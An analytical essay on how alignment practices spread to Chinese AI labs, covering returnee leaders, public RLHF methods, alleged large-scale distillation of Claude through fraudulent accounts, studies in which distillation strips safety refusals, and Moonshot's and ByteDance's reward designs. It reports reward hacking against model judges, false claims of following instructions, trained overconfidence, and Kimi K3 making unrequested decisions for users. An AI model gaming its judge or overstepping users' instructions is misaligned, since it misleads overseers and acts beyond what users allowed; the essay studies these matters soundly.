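Research on companies is more relevant here in one respect, because it studies leaders. Siping Luo, Mary Lovely and David Popp studied Chinese solar manufacturers and linked leaders with foreign experience to more patenting, including at neighbouring companies. But solar manufacturers have good reason to keep their production methods secret, which makes people who know those methods valuable, whereas alignment researchers have published a large share of their methods.

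All these studies also measure quantity, counting papers, grants or patents. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* does the same for Chinese listed companies, though it usefully separates people who worked abroad from those who studied there. A lab could double its patents under a returnee without changing how it trains its models to refuse requests. The research therefore makes it plausible that returnees change organisations, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they change alignment practices.

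### Papers and open code

A paper can describe a complete training method, including the order of the stages, the reward formula and often the settings and code. DPO takes only a few lines of code once a lab has pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and some developers have released such pairs. In 2022 Anthropic published about 170,000 human comparisons from its early work on RLHF, so anyone can train on the judgments of Anthropic's raters without hiring anyone from Anthropic. A year later a group at Peking University released code and data for a variant called Safe RLHF, so a Beijing startup could have learned the technique from a university in the same city.

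Papers are worse at conveying judgment. They seldom explain how bad a test result must be for the company to delay a launch, or what the team tried and dropped. A lab can also copy the wording of a published safety policy without giving anyone the authority to enforce it.

Because the recipes are public, the fact that a lab uses RLHF says nothing about its leader's past. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

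odds of influence after seeing the practice = odds before × P(practice | influence) / P(practice | no influence)

By 2024 nearly every serious lab used some form of preference training. A lab was therefore very likely to use it with or without a returnee leader, so its use barely changes the odds that the leader brought the method. Evidence only helps if the lab would have been unlikely to do the same thing without the leader. A citation to a paper from the leader's old employer is also weak evidence, since any of the lab's researchers could have read it.

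### What model outputs carry

In the simplest kind of distillation, a lab sends a large set of requests to another company's model, the teacher, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the rest. Suppose the teacher answers the drain question with some sympathy, a dry joke and a warning about mixing cleaners. The student learns to produce all three because they are in the text. But the text doesn't include the principle or the rater comparisons that led the teacher's developer to reward the warning, and the student may not warn about another pair of chemicals.

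How much the student model learns about refusing depends on the prompts the lab sends the teacher. If they include requests for poison recipes, the student can learn from the teacher's refusals both when to decline and how to word it. Programming tasks alone produce few refusals to learn from.

In another version, the student model writes its own answers and the teacher model grades them, often against a rubric. The grades then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student learns which kinds of answers the teacher rates highly but picks up little or none of its phrasing, so comparing their writing styles could fail to reveal the teacher's influence.

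A student model can even learn the wrong name for itself. *STEMMA* (2026), which tested whether models keep a consistent identity under pressure, found that models claiming another maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Such claims are rather poor evidence of distillation, though they are often cited as such on social media, because a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from the many ChatGPT transcripts on the web. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) also lists hallucination as a cause. Identity tests can also understate distillation. Phi-4, which Microsoft openly designed around GPT outputs, did not get the highest score on that paper's test.

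Writing style gives better evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked five leading models to name the writer of each text. The three best detectors (two Claude models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) named Claude as the writer of at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

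Detectors sometimes name Claude only because they can't identify the writer, and two of the three did this for most texts by the older Kimi K2. For K3 and GLM-5.3, though, they also cited specific Claude habits. All three cited the same dry wit, one cited endings that return to the opening, and another cited spaces around dashes. They reported these habits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift.

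The timing is hard to explain by the founders' backgrounds. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, but misattributed nearly all of K3's to Claude. Yang ran the company throughout, so his years in Pittsburgh can't explain a change between one release and the next. Z.ai, whose founder trained in China, moved in the same direction. Training on Claude's outputs would explain both cases, at least in tone.

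### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
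|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents; tool use |

Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce the logs, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it uses the post to argue for the chip export controls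 that hold them back.

If Anthropic's account is right, the labs copied almost nothing but skills. Nothing on Moonshot's list concerns refusals or safety. Only DeepSeek's list comes close to alignment, because using Claude to grade answers amounts to borrowing Anthropic's reward model. Even part of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter, though MiniMax had 13 million, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on only about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether any of the rubrics dealt with safety or manners.

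Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the "censorship-safe" replies so it could train its models to steer conversations away from topics such as dissidents and party leaders. The resulting model would evade questions for Chinese political reasons, but in wording that came from an American model. Similar wording would therefore be weak evidence of why the model refuses.

According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google cited one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security traces the suspicions back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

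In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended ordinary distillation as vital to open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing directed them.

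None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports, and a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Beijing had earlier called such claims "groundless", O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*.

Some independent experts question how much of the labs' progress comes from distillation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, thinks Moonshot had far too little time to get K3's abilities from Fable 5. Anthropic could not put a precise figure on the labs' gains from distillation, though its representative called them "meaningful" and "substantial" in an interview with Fox News. I think Moonshot probably both copied on a large scale and did strong research of its own.

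The advisory lists companies both with and without leaders who trained in America. It does not list ByteDance or Tencent. If the allegations are broadly true, similarities in how Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek's models behave may come from Claude and GPT, regardless of what the founders studied.

Model outputs also travel from Chinese labs to American ones. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). If Inkling turns out to share Kimi's habits, that data is a more likely source than former Moonshot staff.

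### Whether refusals survive distillation

Anthropic predicts that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Experiments on small models mostly support this when the new model is trained on the original's ordinary, useful answers.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters became less safe on two measures after it was trained on the outputs of Meditron, a medical model. It failed to refuse 78% of harmful medical requests before the training and 94% afterwards. An automated judge rated 23 of its 50 answers unsafe before the training and 43 afterwards. Meditron itself failed to refuse only 14% of harmful requests, yet the same judge rated 33 of its answers unsafe. Those two results are hard to reconcile, so I wouldn't rely on the exact rates.

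Distillation can also weaken refusals that a student already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) taught harmless tasks to safety-trained students, which became more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each request, could make the loss of safety worse. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge but lose implicit constraints.

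Some of a teacher model's behaviour does carry over to models trained on its outputs, but in a distorted form. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examined models distilled from a teacher that reasons at length before answering. They refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. Yet they declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would often have been sensible. They were better at protecting private information, with leaks under one kind of attack falling from 97% to 50%.

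Distillation can also pass on how a model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, among small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refusal patterns in one carried over to another. In a Llama model distilled from R1, the decision to refuse depended on the first sentence of the reasoning, while in an open model from OpenAI it formed more gradually. One possible reason is that the distilled models had learned to imitate the appearance of deliberation but not to deliberate.

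A lab can deliberately transfer refusals from one model to another. *SafeSteer* (2026) transferred safety behaviour from a teacher model that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, without passing on the over-refusal. Borrowing from a different model family can weaken reasoning, however. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data from a small Qwen model made a small DeepSeek model safer, but data from the DeepSeek model lowered the Qwen model's reasoning performance by 22.6 percentage points.

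Traits may also pass between models through subliminal learning, in which the training data has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that when a teacher model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that tests of distillation usually check skills and overlook such traits. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. Moonshot and DeepSeek train their own base models, so Claude's values are unlikely to reach their models this way.

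These student models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so the results may not hold at its scale. Still, if a large Chinese model reliably refuses dangerous requests, its developer most likely trained it to, perhaps with refusals collected from another model for that purpose. Copying Claude's coding ability would not have produced those refusals as a side effect.

### Four signs of a leader's influence

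With so many other ways to acquire a method, a claim that a leader brought it needs evidence that those routes can't easily explain. Four signs would count:

- Unpublished: the lab used the practice before anyone had described it in public.
- Timing: the practice appeared after the leader arrived.
- Specificity: the leader's former employer used it and few other organisations did.
- Absence elsewhere: labs without such leaders lack it.

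In an invented case, a Chinese lab, Qinghe, hires Lin from an American company, Harbor, in March 2025. Harbor has an unusual routine. Before each release, editors read 500 of the new model's refusals and rewrite any that lecture the user, and Harbor uses the rewrites in training. In June, Qinghe advertises for "refusal editors". Its September technical report describes the same routine, including the 500 samples. Harbor publishes a paper on the routine in December.

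Somebody must have told Qinghe about the routine, or Qinghe thought of it independently. Qinghe was hiring for the job six months before the paper, so it can't have learned the routine from the paper. Distillation doesn't explain it either, because Harbor's outputs might show that its model refuses politely, but not that editors read 500 samples.

Qinghe's January 2025 report on its previous model describes post-training in detail and mentions no editors. The change therefore happened between January and June, and Lin arrived in March. These dates are consistent with Lin having brought the idea, but labs change their methods constantly. If Qinghe also hired two other people from Harbor in February, the dates can't show which of the three brought it.

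How strongly the routine points to Harbor depends on whether other American companies use it too. If former employees of four of them say they have never heard of it, Harbor is a likely source. If all four have refusal editors, Lin may still have brought the practice, but anyone with contacts in California could have done so.

Finally, the case for Lin would be stronger if two rival Chinese labs with home-trained leaders had no such editors in 2025. If one of them had started the same routine in April, independent invention or gossip between labs would look much more likely. This comparison gets weaker with time, because staff who change jobs can spread a practice to a second lab within months.

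Some made-up numbers show how much the evidence for Lin's influence depends on how likely Qinghe was to adopt this routine without it. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that Lin influenced Qinghe's refusals, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that Qinghe would adopt the routine with probability 60% if Lin had influence and 3% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so the odds become 5 to 1 and the probability rises to 83%. If a home-trained rival had the routine too, we might raise the 3% to 20%. The ratio would then fall to 3 and the probability to about 43%. If Qinghe had only adopted RLHF after Lin arrived, the ratio would be about 1 and the probability would stay at about 20%.

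The real cases are harder to test than the invented one. Timing can't help with Yang, because he founded Moonshot and the lab has no earlier work to compare. It can help with Wu and Yao Shunyu, who joined existing teams. But labs seldom say when they adopted a practice internally, so a method may have been in use for a year before it appears in a technical report.

### Influence that leaves no public trace

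One objection is that these signs are too demanding, because much of what a leader passes on is tacit. People learn it by working together and may never write it down. Wu might read fifty model answers before a meeting and ask why one of them lectures the user. After a few such meetings, the team would start fixing lectures in advance, and no technical report would mention it. The African study gives this objection some support, since a search limited to papers written jointly with the returnee would have missed almost the whole effect.

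I think the objection is right: a lab that shows none of the four signs in public may still have absorbed a good deal from its leader's old employer. But the objection gives no reason to believe in any particular influence. If every possible pattern of behaviour fits the theory that Yang brought something home from Google, then the behaviour can't be evidence for it.

Internal records could settle many cases. The most useful would be dated versions of the instructions to raters from before and after a leader's arrival, since a passage that matches unpublished guidelines from the leader's previous employer would be hard to explain any other way. Minutes of release meetings would show who first asked for a test and whether anyone ever delayed a launch because of the result. Training configurations would show when the lab began using a method, rather than when it published it. Interviews with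 staff who were there before and after the leader arrived could fill in the rest, preferably junior staff, who have less reason to flatter the leader.

Outsiders rarely see such material, though lawsuits sometimes make it public. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, as Desai and colleagues note. For the Chinese labs, the public record consists mainly of technical reports, model weights and the models' behaviour.

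## Preference training at Moonshot AI

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), published in July 2025 and revised in February 2026, explains how the company trains Kimi to answer. For maths and coding tasks, a program checks the result and supplies the reward. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no result to check, so K2 compares its own answers, and the better ones earn more reward. Moonshot calls this the self-critique rubric reward.

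### Teaching K2 to judge

During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot taught K2 to judge answers by training it on preference data, which records which of two answers was better. Some of the data came from Moonshot and some from open datasets not named in the report. Some open preference datasets contain American judgments, including Anthropic's public set and UltraFeedback, a popular set from Tsinghua University that consists of GPT-4's ratings. If Moonshot used either one, some of K2's preferences came from an American source, independently of the founders' careers.

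In the reinforcement learning stage, K2 writes several answers to a request, then ranks them as critic by comparing two at a time. It uses core rubrics on Kimi's general values, prescriptive rubrics against particular tricks, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team writes for specific kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but K2 can still weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", presumably the preferences it has already learned, so the rubrics alone aren't enough to fully predict which answer will win.

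Moonshot keeps training the critic while it trains K2. It uses K2's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers to correct the critic, for instance when the critic prefers a maths solution that ends in the wrong number. Moonshot expects the critic's improved judgment to carry over to tasks that have no right answer.

That probably works for some qualities and not for others. A critic that has learned to spot a false step in a proof may also spot one in a medical explanation, but it can't learn from maths problems whether a joke suits someone who has just lost a parent. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot credits the method with gains in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but reports no experiment with a fixed critic, so nobody outside the company knows how much updating the critic helps.

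People liked the finished model. LMSYS Arena is a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth there overall and first among open models. On Moonshot's private set of Chinese questions, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o in 65% of comparisons and lost in 17%. These results are weak evidence for the self-critique method in particular, because they reflect all of K2's training and the private set is Moonshot's own.

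Moonshot also took precautions against answers that fool a judge. It used code to check instructions that code can verify, such as word limits, and a model to judge vaguer ones. A further check caught false claims of having followed an instruction. Moonshot also cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a length limit, mainly to save computing costs, but the limit also made it harder for K2 to win comparisons just by writing more.

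### The training objective

For each request, Moonshot samples K answers from the previous version of the model. It then adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (1/K) · Σᵢ [ r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) ]²

*x* is the request, *yᵢ* is the i-th of the K answers, and Σᵢ sums the squared terms over all K answers. r(x, yᵢ) is the reward for answer *yᵢ*, and r̄(x) is the average reward of the K answers. π_old(yᵢ|x) is the probability that the previous version of the model gave that answer, π(yᵢ|x) is the probability that the current version gives it, and log is the natural logarithm. τ is a positive number that controls how far the update moves the model from the previous version. Moonshot averages the loss over all the requests in its training set.

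Suppose K2 writes two answers to the question about the blocked drain. The better one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the average is 0.5. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the critic's ranking into numbers, but the share of comparisons each answer wins would give these values. With τ = 1, the squared term for the better answer is zero when the logarithm equals 0.5, meaning the model is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as before to give that answer. For the worse answer, the term is zero when the logarithm equals −0.5, meaning the probability is about 0.61 times what it was.

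The model can't always reach both targets, because its probabilities must add up to 100%. If these were the only two possible answers and each started at 50%, the targets would be about 82% and 30%. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the better answer about 71% of the time. A smaller τ allows bigger steps. At τ = 0.5, the multipliers would be 2.72 and 0.37. Moonshot doesn't publish the value of τ it used.

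If all the answers to a request earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request. Moonshot therefore selects maths and logic problems that K2 solves only some of the time.

The logarithm serves a similar purpose to the drift penalty in ordinary RLHF, which keeps the model close to its starting point. But K2's objective keeps the model close to its previous version, which changes as training goes on. If an answer reached the 1.65 target three rounds in a row, it would be about 4.5 times as likely as at the start, and nothing in the formula would return it to its original probability.

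Moonshot took the objective from its January 2025 report on an earlier model, Kimi K1.5. The objective compares each reward with the group's average, as does DeepSeek's older GRPO method. So the formula's immediate sources, at least, are Chinese, and one of its main features was already in use at a lab whose leader was educated in China.

### The published rubrics

Moonshot describes its core rubrics as "the fundamental values of our AI assistant that Kimi cherish". There are three:

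- Clarity and relevance: answer the question fully but briefly, avoid unnecessary detail and long lists, and give a single clear answer when the user expects a choice.
- Conversational fluency and engagement: keep up a natural conversation, offer relevant observations, use follow-up questions with care, and suit the tone to the situation.
- Objective and grounded interaction: stick to the substance of the request, without flattery and without remarks on how odd the question is.

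The two prescriptive rubrics are there to stop reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without giving a better answer:

- Initial praise: don't begin by complimenting the user or the question.
- Explicit justification: don't explain why the answer is good or how well it met the request.

The rule on justification makes sense when a model is the judge. An answer that ends "this covers everything you asked for" may well win a comparison it should have lost, and K2 would soon learn to end every answer that way.

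None of the five rubrics concerns harm, although Moonshot lists safety among the preferences the framework should capture, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and factuality. Taken alone, the rubrics suggest that Kimi's fundamental values are about being pleasant and efficient to talk to. The data team's rubrics may well cover safety, but Moonshot hasn't published them. Moonshot also trains K2 on safety separately, using one model to write attacks and another to judge whether they worked.

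Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may sometimes lead K2 to overstate certainty. The clarity rubric rewards a single decisive answer, even to questions that don't have one, and Moonshot says the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The report suggests that future rubrics could handle uncertainty better.

However, neither of the published prescriptive rules prohibits hedging. One is about compliments, and the other, on justification, is about an answer praising itself. Either Moonshot left at least one rule out of the published list, or the critic applies the justification rule much more broadly than its wording suggests. Either way, the published rubrics don't fully describe what K2 learned.

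This could affect safety as well as style. A good answer to the drain question might include "check the label first, because I can't tell what is in your cleaner". A critic that treats such caution as padding would prefer brisk instructions to pour the cleaner in, and K2 would become slightly less likely to mention the label. Moonshot does not report how often anything like this happens.

### Comparison with InstructGPT and constitutional AI

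| Feature | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares answers | Paid human raters | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | K2 itself, after training on preference data |
| Written criteria | Instructions to raters | A list of principles | Core, prescriptive and instruction-specific rubrics |
| What the criteria cover | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harm | Mainly harm | Conversation and style, in the published rubrics |
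| Source of the reward | A separate reward model | A separate reward model | The critic's own rankings |
| Judge changes during reinforcement learning | No, though OpenAI could retrain it between rounds | No | Yes, using tasks with checkable answers |
| Model rewrites its own answers | No | Yes, in the first phase | Not described |
| Drift penalty measured from | The fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model | The previous version |
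| Extra training on good text | Yes, on ordinary pre-training text | No | Yes, on hand-selected examples |

K2's method most resembles constitutional AI in having a model compare answers against written text, but its purpose is quite different. Anthropic used AI judgments so that people would not have to label thousands of harmful answers, and it wrote its principles for that purpose. Moonshot used AI judgments to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can't grade, and its published criteria would suit almost any company's chatbot.

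K2's training also has no obvious counterpart to the phase in which Anthropic's model criticised an answer and rewrote it. Moonshot uses the term "self-critique" for ranking finished answers, so the names make the two methods sound more alike than they are.

In their older methods, Anthropic and OpenAI both trained a reward model and then kept it fixed. Moonshot updates its critic as K2 trains, so a trick that fooled the critic earlier in training may stop working. But the corrections come from checkable tasks, so K2 and the critic could still share a blind spot about, say, which household chemicals react.

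### What Moonshot credits

Moonshot credits the InstructGPT paper for the PTX loss used in K2's training. OpenAI had found that RLHF made its models worse at some standard language tests, so it mixed pre-training text back in during reinforcement learning. Moonshot does the same with hand-selected, high-quality examples, and reports that this prevents K2 from forgetting valuable material and overfitting to the training tasks. The PTX loss also partly makes up for the lack of a fixed starting point in the main objective.

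Google's influence is clearest in how Moonshot trains for factual accuracy. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google published in January 2025, tests whether a model's answer is supported by a document it has been given. Inspired by this benchmark, Moonshot trained a judge model that checks K2's output sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that the context doesn't support. Moonshot then uses the judge's verdicts as a reward. Moonshot's co-founder Wu Yuxin may have been referring partly to this when he spoke of penalising the model for hallucinating.

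K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 86.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 79.2. K2 had an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained against a judge based on it. But K2 also scored 92.6 on FaithJudge, another test of unsupported claims, between GPT-4.1's 91.0 and Gemini's 93.2, so the improvement is probably real.

The post-training section of *Kimi K2* also credits work from many other places. Moonshot followed WizardLM, the Microsoft method that Jiang Daxin worked on before he founded StepFun, to invent practice tools for K2. It used AutoIF, from Alibaba's Qwen team, to help generate instructions. *Kimi K2* cites two 2022 papers, both with Google researchers among their authors, for keeping only the attempts that a judge approves. It also names τ-bench, whose first author is Tencent's Yao Shunyu, as a test that shows why tool use matters.

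These are the sources one would expect from a team that reads widely. The report cites both Google and Moonshot's Chinese competitors several times. None of its 92 references is the constitutional AI paper or a paper that Yang wrote in the United States. Companies often leave out papers that everyone in the field knows, so the missing constitutional AI citation isn't strong evidence that Moonshot ignored the method. But without that citation, anyone who claims that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's work has to rely on similarities between their methods.

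The list of contributors doesn't show who designed the rubrics. It is alphabetical and includes all four founders among well over a hundred other names.

### Changes in K2.5 and K3

Moonshot added reasoning with K2 Thinking in November 2025 (Willison, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026) and image input with K2.5 on 27 January 2026. K2's critic had mostly graded conversation. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) says that Moonshot, which now calls such judges generative reward models, also used them to grade coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or web pages. Their grades were added to any reward computed by a program.

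Moonshot changed the criteria to match, and its examples of Kimi's values are helpfulness, readiness of the response, relevance, the right amount of detail, the appearance of the output and strict obedience to instructions. Harm is again missing, though these are only examples. To make the judge harder to exploit, Moonshot wrote several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that an answer that suits only one rubric gains less.

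It also revised the objective. Multiplying out the square in K2's formula leaves two parts that training can affect: one makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, and the other penalises large changes in probability. K2.5 keeps both parts but applies them to each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step:

objective = clip( π/π_old ) · (r − r̄) − τ · [ log( π/π_old ) ]²

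Here π and π_old are the new and old probabilities of one token, and training adjusts the model to increase the total. The new feature is the clip, which removes the reward's effect on any token whose probability has changed too much. Moonshot needed it because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities. The discrepancy grows over long, multi-step tasks, and Moonshot found the clip essential for keeping training on them stable. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, also clips, but unlike Moonshot's version, its clipping depends on whether the answer was better or worse than expected.

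Moonshot says it used K2, K2 Thinking and its own specialist models to generate the example answers for fine-tuning K2.5. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's accusation of distillation, published in the same month. If the specialist models had learned from Claude, K2.5 would have learned from Claude indirectly, and Moonshot's description would still be accurate.

K2.6 followed on 20 April 2026 and K3 on 16 July, according to Desai and colleagues. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (Kimi Team, 2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the study notes on *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each domain at each of three effort levels, and then merged them into one model.

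arxiviq's *Kimi K3* explains that the merging step is a kind of distillation. K3 writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of task acts as the teacher. K3's reward depends on how likely the teacher would have been to write the same answer, with a cap so that no single token counts for too much. All nine teachers are Moonshot's own models, so this step doesn't show whether the company copied Claude.

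Moonshot has disclosed less about K3's values. Its launch post on the Kimi site doesn't discuss preference training, and arxiviq's long summary of the technical report mentions no rubrics. Moonshot does acknowledge another side effect of training in the post. Because the company emphasised long and difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises users who need firm limits to write them into their instructions.

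K2's overconfidence and K3's overreach have a similar cause. Moonshot rewarded a useful trait in each model, decisiveness in K2 and persistence in K3, and got too much of it. K3's overreach is more worrying because an agent that misjudges what a user wants can delete files or send messages, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice. Moonshot deserves credit for disclosing both problems, but telling users to restrain K3 themselves is a weak remedy.

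K3's resemblance to Claude in the tests by Desai and colleagues also raises the question of who or what judged its prose. If Moonshot still used a critic with its own standards for style, that critic either rewarded Claude's habits or did too little to remove them.

Moonshot did not publish new rubrics in its launch post for K3.1 Pro.

### Signs of influence

Very little in this record links Moonshot's preference training to Yang's and Wu Yuxin's former workplaces. The closest thing to a personal link concerns self-judging. In January 2024, researchers at Meta published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a version of Llama 2 wrote answers, scored them out of five against written criteria and then trained on the resulting preferences. Jason Weston, who had mentored Yang at Facebook in 2017, co-wrote the paper.

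This connection is weak evidence of influence. Yang's project with Weston used no preference training, the paper appeared more than six years after the internship, and *Kimi K2* doesn't cite it. By the time Moonshot trained K2, any lab could have read the paper. Yang may have paid more attention to it because he knew Weston, but nothing public shows that he did.

Of Moonshot's practices, K2's instruction-specific rubrics are the most likely to have been in use before anyone published the method. K2 came out in the same month as Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, so Moonshot must have developed its rubrics independently of that paper. But OpenAI had described rubric-based rewards for GPT-4 in 2023, and extending them from refusals to other requests is a fairly obvious step. The practice is also too recent for Yang to have learned it in America, and Moonshot's reports contain no evidence that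 a newer recruit brought it.

The practices Moonshot openly borrowed don't closely match where its founders worked either. The PTX loss comes from OpenAI, where none of them worked. The faithfulness judge comes from a public Google benchmark that appeared long after Yang's internship there, and a lab with no ties to Google could have used it in the same way.

Labs with leaders trained in China were also starting to have models judge answers against written text. In April 2025, three months before K2, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua described a reward model that writes its own principles for each request and then criticises the answers against them. This is some evidence against the idea that Moonshot adopted the practice because of Yang's years in Pittsburgh.

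The most useful missing evidence is the set of rubrics that the data team wrote by hand. If Moonshot published even a few hundred of them, outsiders could see what it tells K2 about dangerous requests and whether any of the wording resembles an American company's instructions to its raters.

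## Preference training at ByteDance Seed before and after Wu Yonghui

ByteDance was already training Doubao when Wu Yonghui arrived from Google in February 2025, so we can compare Seed's methods before and after. If Wu brought Google's approach to preference training, its methods should have changed in ways not seen at other labs.

The comparison is weak because the whole field was changing at the same time. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 followed on 20 January 2025. Any well-funded lab would have spent more on reinforcement learning that spring, whoever ran it. ByteDance also began publishing much more about its training in 2025, which can make older methods look new.

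As a rough comparison, DeepSeek and Moonshot also turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and neither had hired a Google vice-president, so Seed's adoption of it is not evidence of Wu's influence.

### ByteDance's work before Wu

In July 2023, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and at ByteDance published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*. They studied why training with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, often fails, with the reward model's scores rising while the answers get worse. Among other fixes, they recommended training the value model, the extra network that estimates the expected score, before changing the language model. They trained their English reward model on about 160,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had released. ByteDance's collaborators were therefore using the judgments of Anthropic's raters 19 months before Wu joined.

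The experiments used small open models, so they are only indirect evidence of how ByteDance trained Doubao. But two authors, Shihan Dou and Wei Shen, share names with contributors to Seed's 2025 reasoning model and are probably the same people. If so, Seed got some of its RLHF expertise from a university in Shanghai.

ByteDance's research arm published *Trustworthy LLMs* a month later. The survey divides alignment into seven areas, including safety, fairness, resistance to misuse and respect for social norms, and subdivides these into 29 categories. It is more a list of things to test than a training method. Its first author, Yang Liu, was also a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, so ByteDance had alignment researchers with American careers well before it hired Wu.

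In January 2024, eight months before OpenAI released o1, ByteDance researchers published ReFT, which used PPO to train a model by rewarding it for correct answers to maths problems. That year ByteDance also released veRL, software that many other labs now use to run reinforcement learning on large models.

The last big model before Wu arrived was Doubao 1.5 Pro, released in January 2025. ByteDance said it had trained the model without any data generated by other models. It had also collected human comparisons and trained a reward model on them, and Seed used both in its next major project.

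### How Seed1.5-Thinking earned its rewards

ByteDance published the technical report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) on 10 April 2025, about two months after Wu arrived. The report describes a model that reasons before it answers, and it gives Seed's most detailed account of its rewards.

Seed had reference answers for maths and science problems, but comparing text character by character would mark 524,288 wrong when the reference answer was 2^19. Seed therefore gave a judge model the question, the reference answer, the new answer and human-written principles for deciding whether the two answers were equivalent. The judge model output YES or NO. Because these principles concern mathematical meaning, they have little in common with Anthropic's constitution.

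The first judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers, and the model in training could exploit its mistakes. Seed trained a second judge to reason through the comparison before giving a verdict. On 456 cases labelled by hand, the first judge was right 82.7% of the time and the second 99.3%. Seed had chosen cases that were difficult for the first judge, so the difference on ordinary problems is much smaller. Both judges scored above 98% on the training examples.

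Creative writing, translation, role-play and general questions have no reference answer. For these, Seed reused requests from Doubao 1.5 Pro's reinforcement learning. It dropped requests whose sampled answers all scored about the same, since the model learns little from them. It also dropped requests on which Doubao had already improved a lot, because more training on them made the model explore too few kinds of answer.

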